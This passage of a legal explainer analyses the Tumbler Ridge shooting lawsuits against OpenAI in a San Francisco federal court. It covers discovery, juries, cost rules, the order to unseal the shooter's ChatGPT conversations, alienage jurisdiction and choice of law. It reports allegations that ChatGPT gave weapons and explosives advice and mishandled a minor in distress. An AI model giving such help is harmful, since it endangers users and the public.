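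The same dispute shows how hard it can be to enforce these rights. Judge Wang found that OpenAI's chosen witness "was not sufficiently or properly prepared" for his 30(b)(6) deposition, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a website that follows AI copyright cases. She also found that his answers and the pattern of objections had frustrated the questioning. In July the newspapers asked the court to penalise OpenAI, alleging that it withheld datasets and chat logs and "chose obstruction", according to O'Brien and Noveck in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs should expect to spend time and money arguing over what OpenAI has to produce.

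The plaintiffs may also have to wait for discovery. The federal rules do not automatically suspend it while a motion to dismiss is pending, but a defendant can ask for a pause, and judges often agree when the motion could end the whole case. If the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs lose on OpenAI's motions, their cases could end before they have questioned anyone.

If the cases move to British Columbia, the plaintiffs would still have a way to seek evidence from witnesses in California. Section 1782 of title 28, a US statute, lets someone with a case in a foreign court ask the federal court where a person lives to order testimony or documents for that case. The plaintiffs could ask the San Francisco court for an order against an individual reviewer. The judge may refuse, and the US Supreme Court said in 2004 that the need for help is weaker when the target is a party to the foreign case, because the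 foreign court can order that party to produce evidence. That reasoning would help OpenAI and Altman more than a former employee. McIntyre reports the plaintiffs' claim that nearly everyone involved in the review was based in California. If so, the statute would be valuable to them, though using it would mean extra litigation in a second country.

According to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026), British Columbia's Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner has also ordered OpenAI to produce documents related to the shooting, and the company is challenging the order. The regulator's investigation costs the families nothing and might lead to a public report. But the regulator decides what to ask for, and the families have no general right to see what it receives.

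### A jury in San Francisco

The Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution preserves the right to a jury in federal suits for damages. Either side can insist on a jury by making a written demand early in the case, and the judge cannot refuse just because the evidence is complicated. A federal civil jury has six to twelve members, and its verdict must be unanimous unless the parties agree otherwise. In California's state courts, nine of twelve jurors can reach a verdict, so the plaintiffs' choice of federal court makes a verdict harder to win in that respect.

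The jury would decide only part of the case. The April plaintiffs also want an order making OpenAI change its safety practices, and a judge would decide whether to grant it. A judge would also decide their claim under the Unfair Competition Law, which does not provide for damages. Even if a jury found OpenAI negligent and awarded a large sum, the judge could decline to make the company change its rules on calling the police.

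In British Columbia, a judge alone hears a civil case unless a party asks for a jury. That party must give notice and pay the jury's costs in advance. The jury has eight members, and six can return a verdict if the others disagree. The other side can object, and the judge may then refuse a jury if the issues are intricate or require a long examination of documents or a scientific investigation, or if a jury would add disproportionate time and expense.

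OpenAI could make a strong objection on those grounds. The court would have to consider how an automated system flags conversations, what psychiatrists can predict from them, and whether calling the police would have prevented a shooting eight months later. Plaintiffs could reply that jurors decide difficult medical cases, and some judges would agree.

Civil juries were already uncommon in British Columbia. They have probably become rarer since May 2021, because many of them heard road accident claims and a no-fault insurance scheme now bars most of those suits. Jury trials are also rare in US federal courts, where fewer than one civil case in a hundred ends in one, because judges dismiss many cases and the parties settle most of the rest. The right to a jury still affects settlements, since each side bases its offers on the result it expects at trial.

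Juries are also less predictable in the United States. Edelson can ask San Francisco jurors for a specific sum, and he has already said how large it might be. Lawyers in British Columbia traditionally do not suggest a figure for pain and suffering to a jury. The Supreme Court of Canada held in 1995 that the judge should tell jurors what the cap is if an award might approach it, and must reduce any award that exceeds it.

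### Who pays the winner's lawyers?

Under the American rule, each side pays its own lawyers whether it wins or loses. The loser usually owes the winner some other expenses, such as court fees, transcripts and copying, but a judge may excuse a person of limited means from paying them. OpenAI could spend millions of dollars defending the Tumbler Ridge cases, win, and recover almost none of its lawyers' fees from the families.

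In British Columbia the loser normally pays only part of the winner's legal fees, which the court calculates from a tariff. The tariff assigns units to each step in a case, and a unit has been worth C$110 in a case of ordinary difficulty and C$170 in a harder one. A day of trial, including preparation, counts for 15 units, so a 40-day trial comes to C$66,000 at the ordinary rate or C$102,000 at the higher one, plus smaller amounts for the earlier steps. Each side's lawyers would probably charge several times as much.

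The loser must also repay the winner's reasonable expenses, including expert witness fees. Those expenses could easily exceed the tariff in a case that involves AI systems, psychiatry and police procedure. If a plaintiff rejects a reasonable settlement offer and does worse at trial, the judge can double the tariff amount for every step after the offer. A defendant with OpenAI's resources could make an early offer to pressure a family to settle.

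The rule can also help plaintiffs. A family that won in British Columbia would recover part of its legal fees on top of its damages, whereas in California the fees normally come out of the damages. The Canadian rule is better for a plaintiff who is nearly certain to win but worse for one with an uncertain claim, and no court in either country has yet held an AI company liable for failing to report a user to the police.

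The plaintiffs might have avoided the risk in British Columbia by bringing a class action, in which one person sues for a whole group. The province's Class Proceedings Act generally prevents either side from recovering its legal costs from the other. But a class action suits people with similar losses, and these plaintiffs range from a child with a catastrophic brain injury to teachers who were physically unharmed.

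### Who can afford a case of this size?

Injured people in both British Columbia and California usually hire lawyers on contingency, meaning the lawyer takes a percentage of what the client recovers and charges no fee if the client loses. Canadians therefore did not have to go abroad to find lawyers who would work without payment in advance. The Law Society of British Columbia allows a contingency fee of up to 40% in an injury or death case that does not involve a motor vehicle. California sets no general maximum outside medical malpractice, but it requires a written agreement telling the client that the fee is negotiable. Agreements there commonly give the lawyer between a third and 40%.

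The same percentage yields a much larger fee in California. The hypothetical parent in the earlier comparison of damages would receive C$25,000 in British Columbia and at least C$2 million in California. A 40% fee would be C$10,000 in British Columbia and at least C$800,000 in California. Few firms would take on OpenAI for C$10,000, however good the claim. In California, the parent would still keep at least C$1.2 million, less expenses.

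The child with a lifelong brain injury would receive about C$12.6 million in British Columbia, and a 40% fee would be about C$5 million. A Canadian firm could justify a long case for that amount, and Rice's firm did file Gebala's suit in the province before anyone else's. Contingency fees therefore explain the choice of California better for the bereaved families than for her.

A firm working on contingency normally also advances the expenses, which in a case like this include experts, transcripts and software for searching millions of documents. If it loses, it may never get the money back. The lawyers can spread much of that expense across 41 suits against the same defendants over the same decision, because they need to question each OpenAI employee only once. They could spread some of it in British Columbia too, where a judge can order related cases to proceed together.

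Outside investors finance some large American lawsuits in return for a share of the proceeds. The San Francisco court requires plaintiffs to disclose these investors in class actions, but not routinely in individual suits like these, so the public may not find out if an investor has a stake in the Tumbler Ridge cases.

In both places, children have an extra safeguard because a lawyer cannot settle a child's claim and take a fee without outside approval. In a large case, that approval must come from a judge. This matters here because many of the plaintiffs are students.

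### The order to release the shooter's conversations

Most of what one side gives the other in discovery never becomes public, because the federal rules bar the parties from filing it with the court until they use it in the case. Once a party attaches a document to a motion, anyone can normally read it. The conversations between Van Rootselaar and ChatGPT were attached to a motion this autumn, and OpenAI and Altman asked the court to keep them secret.

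The federal appeals court for the western states set out the main test for requests to seal court records in *Kamakana v. City and County of Honolulu* (2006). Courts start from a strong presumption that the public may see these records. To seal records connected to a motion that bears on the merits, a party must give compelling reasons, backed by specific facts, that outweigh the public's interest. Neither embarrassment nor the prospect of more lawsuits is enough. The San Francisco court's local rules also require requests to be narrow, so a party can't ask to seal a whole document if blacking out a few lines would be enough.

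Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley applied this test on 3 December. According to The Canadian Press's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), she found that the defendants had not "met their burden" of showing specific, compelling reasons for secrecy. She called a "blanket" request "particularly inappropriate" because the media had already published many of the conversations. The magazine Mother Jones had run two articles about them since September.

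OpenAI relied on three arguments, and they failed for different reasons:

- **Privacy law in British Columbia.** Corley dismissed this as a "vague reference". The motions had been pending for more than a month, and no person or body in the province had claimed a privacy interest.
- **The police investigation.** The Royal Canadian Mounted Police is still investigating the shooting, and publicity can damage an investigation. But the force had not asked the court to seal anything. Nor had the provincial government, which opposes sealing.
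- **The Stored Communications Act.** This US statute of 1986 restricts the disclosure of people's electronic communications by the companies that carry or store them. Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that it applies to ChatGPT.

The first two arguments might have been much stronger if someone else had made them. An affidavit from a police officer explaining how publication would harm the investigation would have given the judge specific facts to weigh. Instead, OpenAI was asserting the interests of Canadian bodies that had stayed silent or disagreed with it, even as it fought an order from the province's privacy regulator.

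The argument about the Stored Communications Act could matter far beyond Tumbler Ridge. Congress wrote the Act with services such as email in mind, where a company handles messages between other people. ChatGPT users exchange messages with the company's own product, so whether the Act fits is debatable. Corley found that OpenAI failed to prove its point, so OpenAI or another company could still argue it better in another case.

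Corley did allow some secrecy. The plaintiffs themselves had asked for narrow redactions, including of passages in which ChatGPT allegedly gave advice about weapons and explosives. She kept those passages out of the release and gave the two sides 14 days to meet about a "narrowly tailored proposal" for filing them under seal. But she refused the plaintiffs' request to redact possible sexual content involving a minor, writing that how ChatGPT responded to a user who identified herself as a minor with mental health problems is a "central issue in these cases".

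Corley ordered the release of the conversations for 8 December. As of 5 December, OpenAI could still ask her or the appeal court to delay it. The conversations could help the plaintiffs show how the product behaved and how dangerous the shooter looked to anyone who read them. To show who at OpenAI decided against calling the police, the plaintiffs would need internal records that the order does not cover.

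### Would the conversations have stayed secret in British Columbia?

Canadian courts probably would not have sealed the documents if the plaintiffs had filed them there. The Supreme Court of Canada restated the rule on open courts in *Sherman Estate v. Donovan* (2021). A Toronto couple had died in an apparent double murder, and their estate trustees wanted to seal the estate files to protect the family's privacy and safety. The court refused. Anyone who wants secrecy must show that openness poses a serious risk to an important public interest, that no lesser measure would prevent it, and that the benefits of secrecy outweigh the harm. Privacy counts only when disclosure would expose something so personal that it threatens a person's dignity.

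OpenAI would have had to meet a test about as strict as Corley's. A Canadian judge might have hesitated more over the sexual content, since it touches on dignity in that sense, but the person it concerns is dead and accused of murdering eight people. Her surviving relatives could have raised their own interest.

The two systems differ more over material that nobody has filed. In British Columbia, anyone who receives documents or answers in discovery automatically promises the court to use them only for that lawsuit. Lawyers call this the implied undertaking, and the Supreme Court of Canada enforced it in *Juman v. Doucette* (2008), a British Columbia case. A small child had suffered a brain injury in the care of a Vancouver childcare worker, the parents had sued, and the police wanted to know what the worker had said in discovery. The court held that no one, including the parents, could give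 her answers to the police without a judge's permission, although the police could seek a warrant. The promise survives a settlement and lapses only for material used in open court.

In American federal courts, by contrast, a plaintiff may show discovery material to a journalist, a legislator or another lawyer unless a judge orders otherwise. In practice, a technology company almost always obtains a protective order, which restricts what the other side can do with documents the company marks confidential. OpenAI would probably get one here, so the difference in what the public sees before trial may be small.

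The benefit could be larger for Edelson's other clients, because evidence about how OpenAI reviews dangerous conversations could also be useful in his firm's suits over the deaths of Adam Raine and Suzanne Adams. The federal appeal court for the western states has strongly favoured letting plaintiffs in related suits share discovery, even when a protective order covers it, so that they don't have to collect the same evidence twice. In British Columbia, a lawyer would need OpenAI's consent or a judge's permission to use documents obtained in one client's case for another client.

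## Can a US federal court hear Canadians' claims over a shooting in Canada?

A US federal court can almost certainly hear these claims. It needs power over the type of dispute (subject-matter jurisdiction) and over the defendants (personal jurisdiction), and the plaintiffs must file in a proper district (venue). OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters largely satisfies the personal jurisdiction and venue requirements. Subject-matter jurisdiction is more technical because it depends on who owns one of the companies. A court that has jurisdiction may still decline to hear a case under a doctrine called forum non conveniens. OpenAI has invoked this doctrine to ask that the cases be sent to British Columbia, a request that presupposes the court has jurisdiction.

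### Why state-law claims can be in federal court

California's state courts can hear almost any civil case, but federal courts can hear only the types that the Constitution and Congress allow. One type is a claim under federal law, but the families have none. Their negligence, wrongful death and product liability claims do not arise under federal law, and the Unfair Competition Law is a California statute. The families therefore have to rely on another type, which depends on who the parties are.

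Section 1332(a)(2) of title 28 of the US Code gives federal courts alienage jurisdiction, the power to hear disputes between foreign citizens and citizens of a US state when more than $75,000 is at stake. The section applies wherever the harm happened and whichever place's law governs the claim. After the War of Independence, British merchants struggled to collect American debts in state courts, and Alexander Hamilton argued in 1788 that one state's injustice to a foreigner could draw the whole country into war. Congress opened the federal courts to foreigners when it created them the following year.

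Edelson is talking about a billion dollars, far above the $75,000 threshold, but the hypothetical parent in the earlier comparison would receive only C$25,000 under British Columbia law. Federal judges accept the amount a plaintiff claims in good faith unless it is legally certain that the plaintiff cannot recover that much. A parent with a reasonable argument for California damages therefore meets the threshold, and a later ruling that British Columbia law applies would probably not change that.

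### Who owns OpenAI OpCo?

Alienage jurisdiction does not cover a suit by one foreigner against another. The federal appeals court for the western states held in 1989 that this applies even when the two foreigners come from different countries and the plaintiff is also suing Americans. The Canadian plaintiffs therefore need every defendant to be solely American.

A corporation is a citizen of the place where it is incorporated and the place where it has its headquarters, regardless of its shareholders' nationality. OpenAI Group PBC is a Delaware corporation based in California. The Japanese company SoftBank is one of its largest investors, but that stake does not make OpenAI Japanese.

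One of the defendants, OpenAI OpCo, LLC, is a limited liability company, an American form of business that courts do not treat as a corporation when determining citizenship. It has the citizenship of each of its owners, called members, however small their share. If a member is itself an LLC, the court looks at that company's members, and so on until it reaches people or corporations. Mark Stacey's complaint therefore traces OpenAI OpCo's owners and alleges that none of them is Canadian. Outsiders often can't find out who all the members are, and the appeal court decided in 2014 that a plaintiff may allege their citizenship on information and belief. Since 2022, a federal rule has also required the parties to disclose their own citizenship in these cases.

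Strictly, the absence of Canadians is not enough, since a British or Japanese member would cause the same problem.

OpenAI's ownership has been hard to trace before. In 2023, Georgia radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for libel over false statements by ChatGPT. OpenAI moved the case from state to federal court, where it had to explain its citizenship. The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog by law professors, reported that the subsidiary OpenAI, L.L.C. was a citizen of a long list of states, including Alaska and Arizona. The case returned to a Georgia state court, where OpenAI won in 2025.

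The chain is probably shorter now. *OpenAI corporate structure*, by the Wikimedia Commons contributor Domdomegg, quotes a disclosure that OpenAI filed in November 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit. The disclosure shows that one of the companies above OpenAI OpCo converted from an LLC into a corporation, OAI Corporation, in September 2023. A court tracing citizenship no longer needs to look past that corporation to the investors and employees further up.

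OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), filed with California's Secretary of State in January 2026, gives a similar picture. It lists OpenAI Global, LLC as the 99% owner of OpenAI OpCo, and Microsoft and OAI Corporation as the members of OpenAI Global. Microsoft is a citizen of Washington state, where it is incorporated and has its headquarters. If OAI Corporation is incorporated and based in the United States, as seems likely, this branch of the ownership contains no foreigners.

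The form does not identify the owner of the remaining 1% of OpenAI OpCo. Stacey's complaint lists the OpenAI Foundation, the group's nonprofit parent, as a member, but the form doesn't. The foundation may hold that 1%. If so, the discrepancy is harmless, because the foundation is a Delaware corporation with its headquarters in California.

Suppose instead that a British investor owned 0.1% of OpenAI OpCo directly. OpenAI OpCo would then be a British citizen as well as an American one, and no Canadian could use alienage jurisdiction to sue it. The judge could drop OpenAI OpCo from the case and keep the other defendants, since people who jointly cause an injury do not usually have to be sued together. But the plaintiffs would then have to sue OpenAI OpCo, the operating company, separately in state court.

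The problem can also end a case after a verdict. In *Grupo Dataflux v. Atlas Global* (2004), a Texas partnership sued a Mexican company in federal court and won a US$750,000 jury verdict. A partnership takes the citizenship of all its partners, just as an LLC takes that of its members, and two of the partners were Mexican when it sued. They left the partnership before the trial, but the US Supreme Court still ordered the case dismissed, because this kind of jurisdiction depends on the parties' citizenship on the day of filing. Neither side can waive the defect, so OpenAI could raise it even after losing a trial.

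### An American living in Tumbler Ridge

A US citizen who has settled in Canada has less access to federal court than a Canadian neighbour. To count as a citizen of a US state under section 1332, a person must be an American citizen and have a permanent home in that state. An American settled in Tumbler Ridge has no home state but is not a foreigner, so none of the section's categories fits. The Supreme Court applied this rule in 1989 to an American living in Venezuela, whom it described as "stateless", and allowed the courts to drop him from the case so that the rest could continue.

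Dual citizens have the same difficulty, because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, counts only their American nationality. With 41 suits by people from a town in western Canada, at least one plaintiff may well be a US citizen too. Because the suits were filed separately, a problem with one plaintiff's citizenship cannot affect another family's case.

When someone sues on behalf of an estate or a child, however, the court generally considers the citizenship of the dead person or the child. An American mother in Tumbler Ridge could therefore probably bring her Canadian child's survival claim in federal court, but would have to bring her own wrongful-death claim in state court.

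Unless otherwise stated, the examples in this table assume that more than $75,000 is at stake and that OpenAI OpCo has only American members, including Microsoft as an indirect member.

| Plaintiff | Defendant | Can a federal court hear the claim under section 1332? |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian living in Tumbler Ridge | OpenAI OpCo | yes |
| Canadian living in Tumbler Ridge | OpenAI OpCo, with one British member | no |
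| Canadian living in Tumbler Ridge | OpenAI Group PBC, with Japanese shareholders | yes |
| American or dual citizen living in Tumbler Ridge | OpenAI OpCo | no |
| American who moved from Tumbler Ridge to Seattle before suing | OpenAI OpCo | no, because both are citizens of Washington |
| Province of British Columbia | OpenAI OpCo | yes, under a separate provision |

### The province as a plaintiff

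British Columbia filed its suit in the same federal court as the families (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, quotes the province's central allegation: "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy." The province also alleges that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe although its protections were inadequate. The province plans to spend any money it wins on the town, including a replacement for the school where the shooting took place.

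A government is not a citizen of anywhere, so section 1332(a)(2) does not fit the province well. The natural basis for its case is section 1332(a)(4), which covers a suit by "a foreign state" against citizens of US states. Section 1603(a), part of a 1976 law on the immunity of foreign governments, defines that term to include "a political subdivision of a foreign state", and a Canadian province is plainly one. The school district probably qualifies too, as a subdivision or a public body. If not, it could sue as a Canadian corporation under the provision the families use.

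British Columbia has sued in a US federal court before. In 1979 the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals ruled against the province in a case over logging taxes that it said Oregon residents owed. The province lost because US courts do not collect foreign taxes, not because it was a Canadian province.

It is in a better position than an American state would be. The Supreme Court has long held that a US state is not a citizen of itself, and Congress has not given states a provision like section 1332(a)(4). If the shooting had happened in Oregon, the state government could not have used section 1332 to bring the same negligence claim in a federal trial court.

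The province still needs American defendants, so a foreign member of OpenAI OpCo would be a problem for its suit too. The province's law firm, Stranch, Jennings & Garvey, announced that it would evaluate "jurisdictional strategies" in California, which suggests that the province considered such questions before filing. According to The Canadian Press, the December order to release the shooter's conversations came in the suits by the victims, the families and the province. But that order is not a ruling on jurisdiction, and a judge must dismiss a case whenever it becomes clear that the court lacks jurisdiction.

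### Why OpenAI can be sued at its headquarters

The US Constitution protects defendants from being sued in a court with which they have too little connection. The leading case on when a company can be sued in a court over events anywhere in the world is *Daimler AG v. Bauman* (2014), which began in the same federal district as the Tumbler Ridge suits. Twenty-two residents of Argentina alleged that Daimler's Argentine subsidiary had helped the military dictatorship kidnap, torture and kill workers between 1976 and 1983. They sued the German parent company in California, where another subsidiary sold Mercedes cars.

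The Supreme Court rejected the suit. It held that a company can be sued in a state over claims unconnected to that state only if the company is "at home" there, which normally means it is incorporated or headquartered there. Selling many cars in California was not enough.

The same rule helps the Canadians, because OpenAI is at home in California. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* lists a San Francisco address for OpenAI OpCo, and the company promised the California Attorney General (2025) that its nonprofit and its public benefit corporation would have their headquarters in the state. In its motion to send the cases to British Columbia, quoted by the legal news service MLex (2026), OpenAI refers to "companies that happen to be headquartered in the state". OpenAI is playing down California's interest in the cases, but it concedes the fact on which personal jurisdiction depends. Altman can also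 be sued in California because he lives in San Francisco.

The court would probably have power over OpenAI even without the headquarters rule, because the claims arise from a decision the company allegedly made in California. According to Weichel, when reporters asked Sharma why the province had sued in the United States, she said the decision not to report the shooter's use of ChatGPT was made there.

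Venue is equally simple. A plaintiff may file in a district where one defendant resides, if all the defendants reside in that state, or where "a substantial part of the events or omissions" behind the claim occurred. Stacey's allegations fit both grounds, because he says OpenAI is based in San Francisco and its leaders decided there not to call the police. Substantial parts of the events can occur in more than one place, so San Francisco can still qualify if OpenAI objects that the shooting and much else happened in British Columbia.

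### Why not a California state court?

The families could have filed in San Francisco Superior Court, the state trial court. It has no $75,000 threshold, and its jurisdiction doesn't depend on who owns an LLC. According to CP24, other plaintiffs had brought multiple suits against OpenAI in both state and federal courts in the months before the first Tumbler Ridge filings.

If the families had sued in California state court, OpenAI could not easily have moved the cases to federal court. A defendant can normally do this, a step called removal, if the plaintiff could have filed in federal court in the first place. But section 1441(b)(2) of title 28 bars removal when federal jurisdiction rests only on the parties' citizenship and a defendant is a citizen of the state where the plaintiff sued. Removal in such cases is meant to protect outsiders from local prejudice, and a California company doesn't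 need that protection in California. Some defendants get around the bar by removing a case before they formally receive the complaint, a tactic called snap removal, but federal judges in California disagree about whether it is allowed.

The families' lawyers and Sharma gave reasons for suing in the United States, such as higher damages and the location of witnesses, but these apply equally to both courts. The families' reasons for preferring the federal court can only be inferred.

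Edelson's other AI cases show no fixed preference between state and federal court. Edelson PC's list of these cases (2026) includes the Raine suit in San Francisco Superior Court and a federal suit against Google over the death of a Florida man who had used its Gemini chatbot. The Raines are Californians, so they could not have used section 1332 against a Californian company. In the same month as the first Tumbler Ridge suits, the firm chose state court for a woman who alleges that ChatGPT helped her former partner harass her. Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026) in that case names four OpenAI companies, including two LLCs, and state court does not require anyone to trace the LLCs' members.

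*Stangvik v. Shiley* (1991) may best explain the Tumbler Ridge families' choice of court. In that case, California's Supreme Court considered when the state's courts should leave a foreigner's case to another country. The families of two men from Norway and Sweden sued Shiley, a Californian manufacturer, after the men died with its artificial heart valves implanted. The families argued that much of the evidence was in California because Shiley had designed and made the valves there. The trial judge put the case on hold so that the families could sue in Scandinavia, and the Supreme Court agreed.

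The court gave the foreign families' choice of California little weight, although it accepted that a company's home state is presumably a convenient place for it to defend itself. It also held that California's more generous law should not count unless the other country offers no real remedy. That would be an awkward precedent for the Tumbler Ridge families, whose lawyers have openly said that they came to California partly because British Columbia's damages are too low.

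A state judge would have had to follow *Stangvik*, which has very similar facts. A federal judge applies a separate federal version of the rule and is not bound by that decision, though the families could still lose on this issue. By choosing federal court, they gave up the chance of a state-court order like the one in *Stangvik*. The judge there paused the case instead of dismissing it, and made Shiley promise to accept the Scandinavian courts' authority and make its documents and employees available. A paused case can resume in California if the foreign court turns out to be unavailable.

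OpenAI's free speech defence is another possible reason for choosing federal court. California's anti-SLAPP law lets a defendant ask a judge to strike out claims based on speech about a public issue unless the plaintiff can show a probability of winning. In state court, this motion automatically pauses discovery, and a defendant who loses can appeal immediately. Federal courts in California do not apply the automatic pause when the motion disputes the facts, and in October 2025 the federal appeal court for the western states ended the right to an immediate appeal in those courts. OpenAI might not have won such a motion, since the main accusation is that it stayed silent, but in state court it could have used one to delay the questioning of its employees.

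The families may also have wanted to keep their cases separate from the other ChatGPT suits. California can assign similar state cases to one judge, and most of the early ChatGPT suits concerned users who harmed themselves. That judge might have put questions about suicide and addictive design ahead of the question of when a company must call the police.

A federal case can run alongside related state cases. Suzanne Adams's estate sued OpenAI in state court, and the estate of her son, who killed her and then himself, sued in the San Francisco federal court. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the son's case. Two weeks before the first Tumbler Ridge filings, he refused because the two cases did not overlap enough, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Law360's page on the son's case, *Emily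 Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025), quotes his "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve the federal one. The Tumbler Ridge suits have even less in common with the state cases, so OpenAI would struggle to get them paused on that ground.

If OpenAI OpCo turned out to have a foreign member, the families could still sue the company in state court. California generally allows two years to sue over an injury or death, which gives the adults until February 2028, and children usually have longer. In state court, OpenAI could cite *Stangvik* in its favor.

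## Which law would decide liability and damages?

A judge in San Francisco may have to apply the law of British Columbia. Choice of law, which determines which place's law governs a claim, is separate from which court hears the case. American judges often apply foreign law to accidents abroad. The money the families hope to gain by suing in California depends on this decision. If the San Francisco judge applied British Columbia's rules on death damages, the hypothetical parent in the earlier comparison would receive the same C$25,000 as in a Canadian court. As of 5 December, no ruling on choice of law had been reported in the Tumbler Ridge cases.

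### Why a federal judge follows California's rules

In *Klaxon v. Stentor* (1941), the US Supreme Court held that a federal court must use the choice-of-law rules of the state where it sits. Otherwise, a plaintiff could change the applicable law by suing in federal court instead of a state court in the same city. In that case, a New York company had won $100,000 from a Delaware company in a Delaware federal court and then asked for interest under a New York statute. The lower courts granted the interest without considering what a Delaware state judge would have done, and the Supreme Court reversed them.

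The rule also covers deaths abroad. In 1975 the Supreme Court heard a case about an artillery shell that exploded too early in Cambodia, killing one American soldier and injuring another. The appeals court had ignored Cambodian law because it thought Cambodia had no stake in the case. The Supreme Court told it to follow the choice-of-law rules of Texas, where the case began, even if those rules led to Cambodian law. The Ninth Circuit, in *Klingebiel v. Lockheed Aircraft Corporation* (1974), likewise treated California law as binding in suits over the deaths of foreign nationals, though that dispute concerned only the deadline for suing.

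Judge Corley can therefore disregard *Stangvik*, the California decision on sending foreign plaintiffs back to their home courts, but she must follow California's Supreme Court on choice of law as closely as a state judge would.

### The governmental interest test

California judges once applied the law of the place of the wrong to every issue in an injury case. Under that rule, British Columbia law would have governed the Tumbler Ridge suits throughout. The Supreme Court of California abandoned it in *Reich v. Purcell* (1967), in which a Californian driver had collided in Missouri with a family from Ohio, killing the mother and one of her sons. Missouri capped damages for a death at $25,000, and the two sides had agreed that damages for the mother's death would otherwise be $55,000. The court refused to apply the cap because neither side came from a place that limited such damages, so Missouri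 had no interest in applying its own limit.

Judges now use what they call the governmental interest test. A place has an "interest" in a rule if applying it to the case would serve the rule's purpose. The Supreme Court of California, in *McCann v. Foster Wheeler* (2010), set out three steps:

1. The judge asks whether the two places' laws differ on the particular issue. If they don't, there is nothing to choose.
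2. If they do, the judge asks whether each place has a real interest in applying its own law to these facts. If only one has, its law applies.
3. If both have, the judge asks whose interest would be more impaired if the court ignored its law, and applies that law.

The third step does not depend on which law is fairer, so Corley could have to apply British Columbia's law on bereaved parents even if she thought it outdated.

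California law is the starting point. A party who wants foreign law must ask for it in time, give the written notice the federal rules require, and show that applying it would serve the foreign jurisdiction's interest. After Corley's response to its privacy argument, OpenAI would be wise to identify the exact foreign rules it wants her to apply.

Judges apply the test issue by issue, so one trial can combine the laws of two places. The table uses the earlier example of a parent whose child was killed. It again assumes that a jury values the lost companionship at C$10 million and assigns OpenAI 20% of the fault. It excludes punitive damages and the estate's claim.

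| Law on damages for a death | Law on sharing the blame | The parent receives from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| California | California | C$2,025,000 |
| California | British Columbia | C$10,025,000 |
| British Columbia | either | C$25,000 |

The parent would recover the most if the court combined California's generous damages with British Columbia's rule that an innocent plaintiff can generally collect everything from one wrongdoer. OpenAI would answer that California voters passed their 1986 limit on such recovery to protect defendants like it. A judge would probably agree, but the families would lose little by asking for the combination.

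### Where the accident happened

The families' best-known precedent involves a foreign limit on damages. In January 1969, Antonio Hurtado, a visitor from Zacatecas, Mexico, was riding in his cousin's car in Sacramento County, California, when it hit a parked pickup truck, killing him. His widow and children, who lived in Mexico, sued the cousin and the truck's owner, both Californians. Mexican law capped their damages at 24,334 pesos, then worth $1,946.72.

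In *Hurtado v. Superior Court* (1974), the Supreme Court of California unanimously refused to apply Mexico's cap on damages. It reasoned that a government limits damages to protect local defendants from excessive burdens, not to deprive widows and orphans of compensation. Mexico had no defendant to protect, so it had no interest in applying its cap. The court also rejected the defendant's argument that foreigners should never recover more than they could at home.

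This reasoning appears to fit OpenAI, a Californian defendant that wants the benefit of a Canadian limit. But the fatal accident in *Hurtado* happened in California. The court explained that California has an interest in deterring conduct that wrongfully takes life "within its borders", and that the prospect of unlimited damages strengthens the deterrent. It did not say whether California has the same interest when people die abroad.

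Six years later, a lower court faced almost the same dispute, but with the accident on the other side of the border. Steven Burger, a Californian, hit Ismael Hernandez with a car in Baja California, Mexico, where Hernandez lived. Mexican law limited Hernandez's damages to $2,000, and both sides agreed that he would have received substantially more under California law. In *Hernandez v. Burger* (1980), the California Court of Appeal applied the Mexican limit. It reasoned that California had no interest in deterring careless driving in Mexico and would not have to support an injured man who lived there. It also reasoned that Mexico might attract more American tourists by limiting their liability, and might have granted a right to damages only because the amount was limited.

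*Hernandez* is a better precedent for OpenAI than *Hurtado* is for the families, since the injury happened in the victim's own country. The families can still distinguish it because OpenAI's leaders allegedly decided in California not to call the police. In *Hernandez*, Burger was in Mexico when he hit Hernandez, and California's only connections with the case were that the defendants lived there and the suit was filed there.

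### Foster Wheeler's boiler

*McCann* is more recent, and its defendant was a company. In July 1957 Terry McCann, a trainee at an oil refinery in Oklahoma, watched workers insulate a boiler, allegedly with asbestos. He moved to California in 1975, and in 2005 doctors there diagnosed him with mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. He sued Foster Wheeler, the New York company that had designed the boiler. An Oklahoma statute barred such claims ten years after construction was finished, while California law would have allowed his.

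The court found that California had an interest in seeing its residents compensated for asbestos diseases, and that Oklahoma had an interest in setting a definite time limit on the liability of those who design and build its structures. It applied Oklahoma law because Oklahoma's interest would have suffered more if set aside. No company could rely on the time limit if a worker could escape it by moving to another state.

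OpenAI can use two parts of this reasoning. First, the Supreme Court of California held that a state which limits business liability normally means to protect outside companies too, and noted that *Hurtado* had involved private motorists. It rejected the lower court's view that Oklahoma had little interest in protecting a New York company. Second, it held that designing and building the boiler in New York did not weaken Oklahoma's interest in protecting Foster Wheeler. OpenAI can argue by analogy that British Columbia's limits protect a company that works from San Francisco and serves customers in the province.

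The families can reply that McCann's only basis for invoking California law was that he had moved there years after the exposure. The court added that California would have the predominant interest if a company's conduct in California exposed people to a toxic substance. An alleged decision in San Francisco to keep quiet about a dangerous user is conduct in California, even though the victims were in Canada.

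### British Columbia's limits on death damages

British Columbia law plainly differs from California's here because it gives a bereaved parent nothing for lost companionship. The purpose of that limit is harder to determine. The English judges who introduced it in 1852 feared that juries might ruin defendants if asked to value a family's anguish in money. Protecting defendants is the kind of purpose *Hurtado* described, and British Columbia has little reason to protect a Californian company from ruin.

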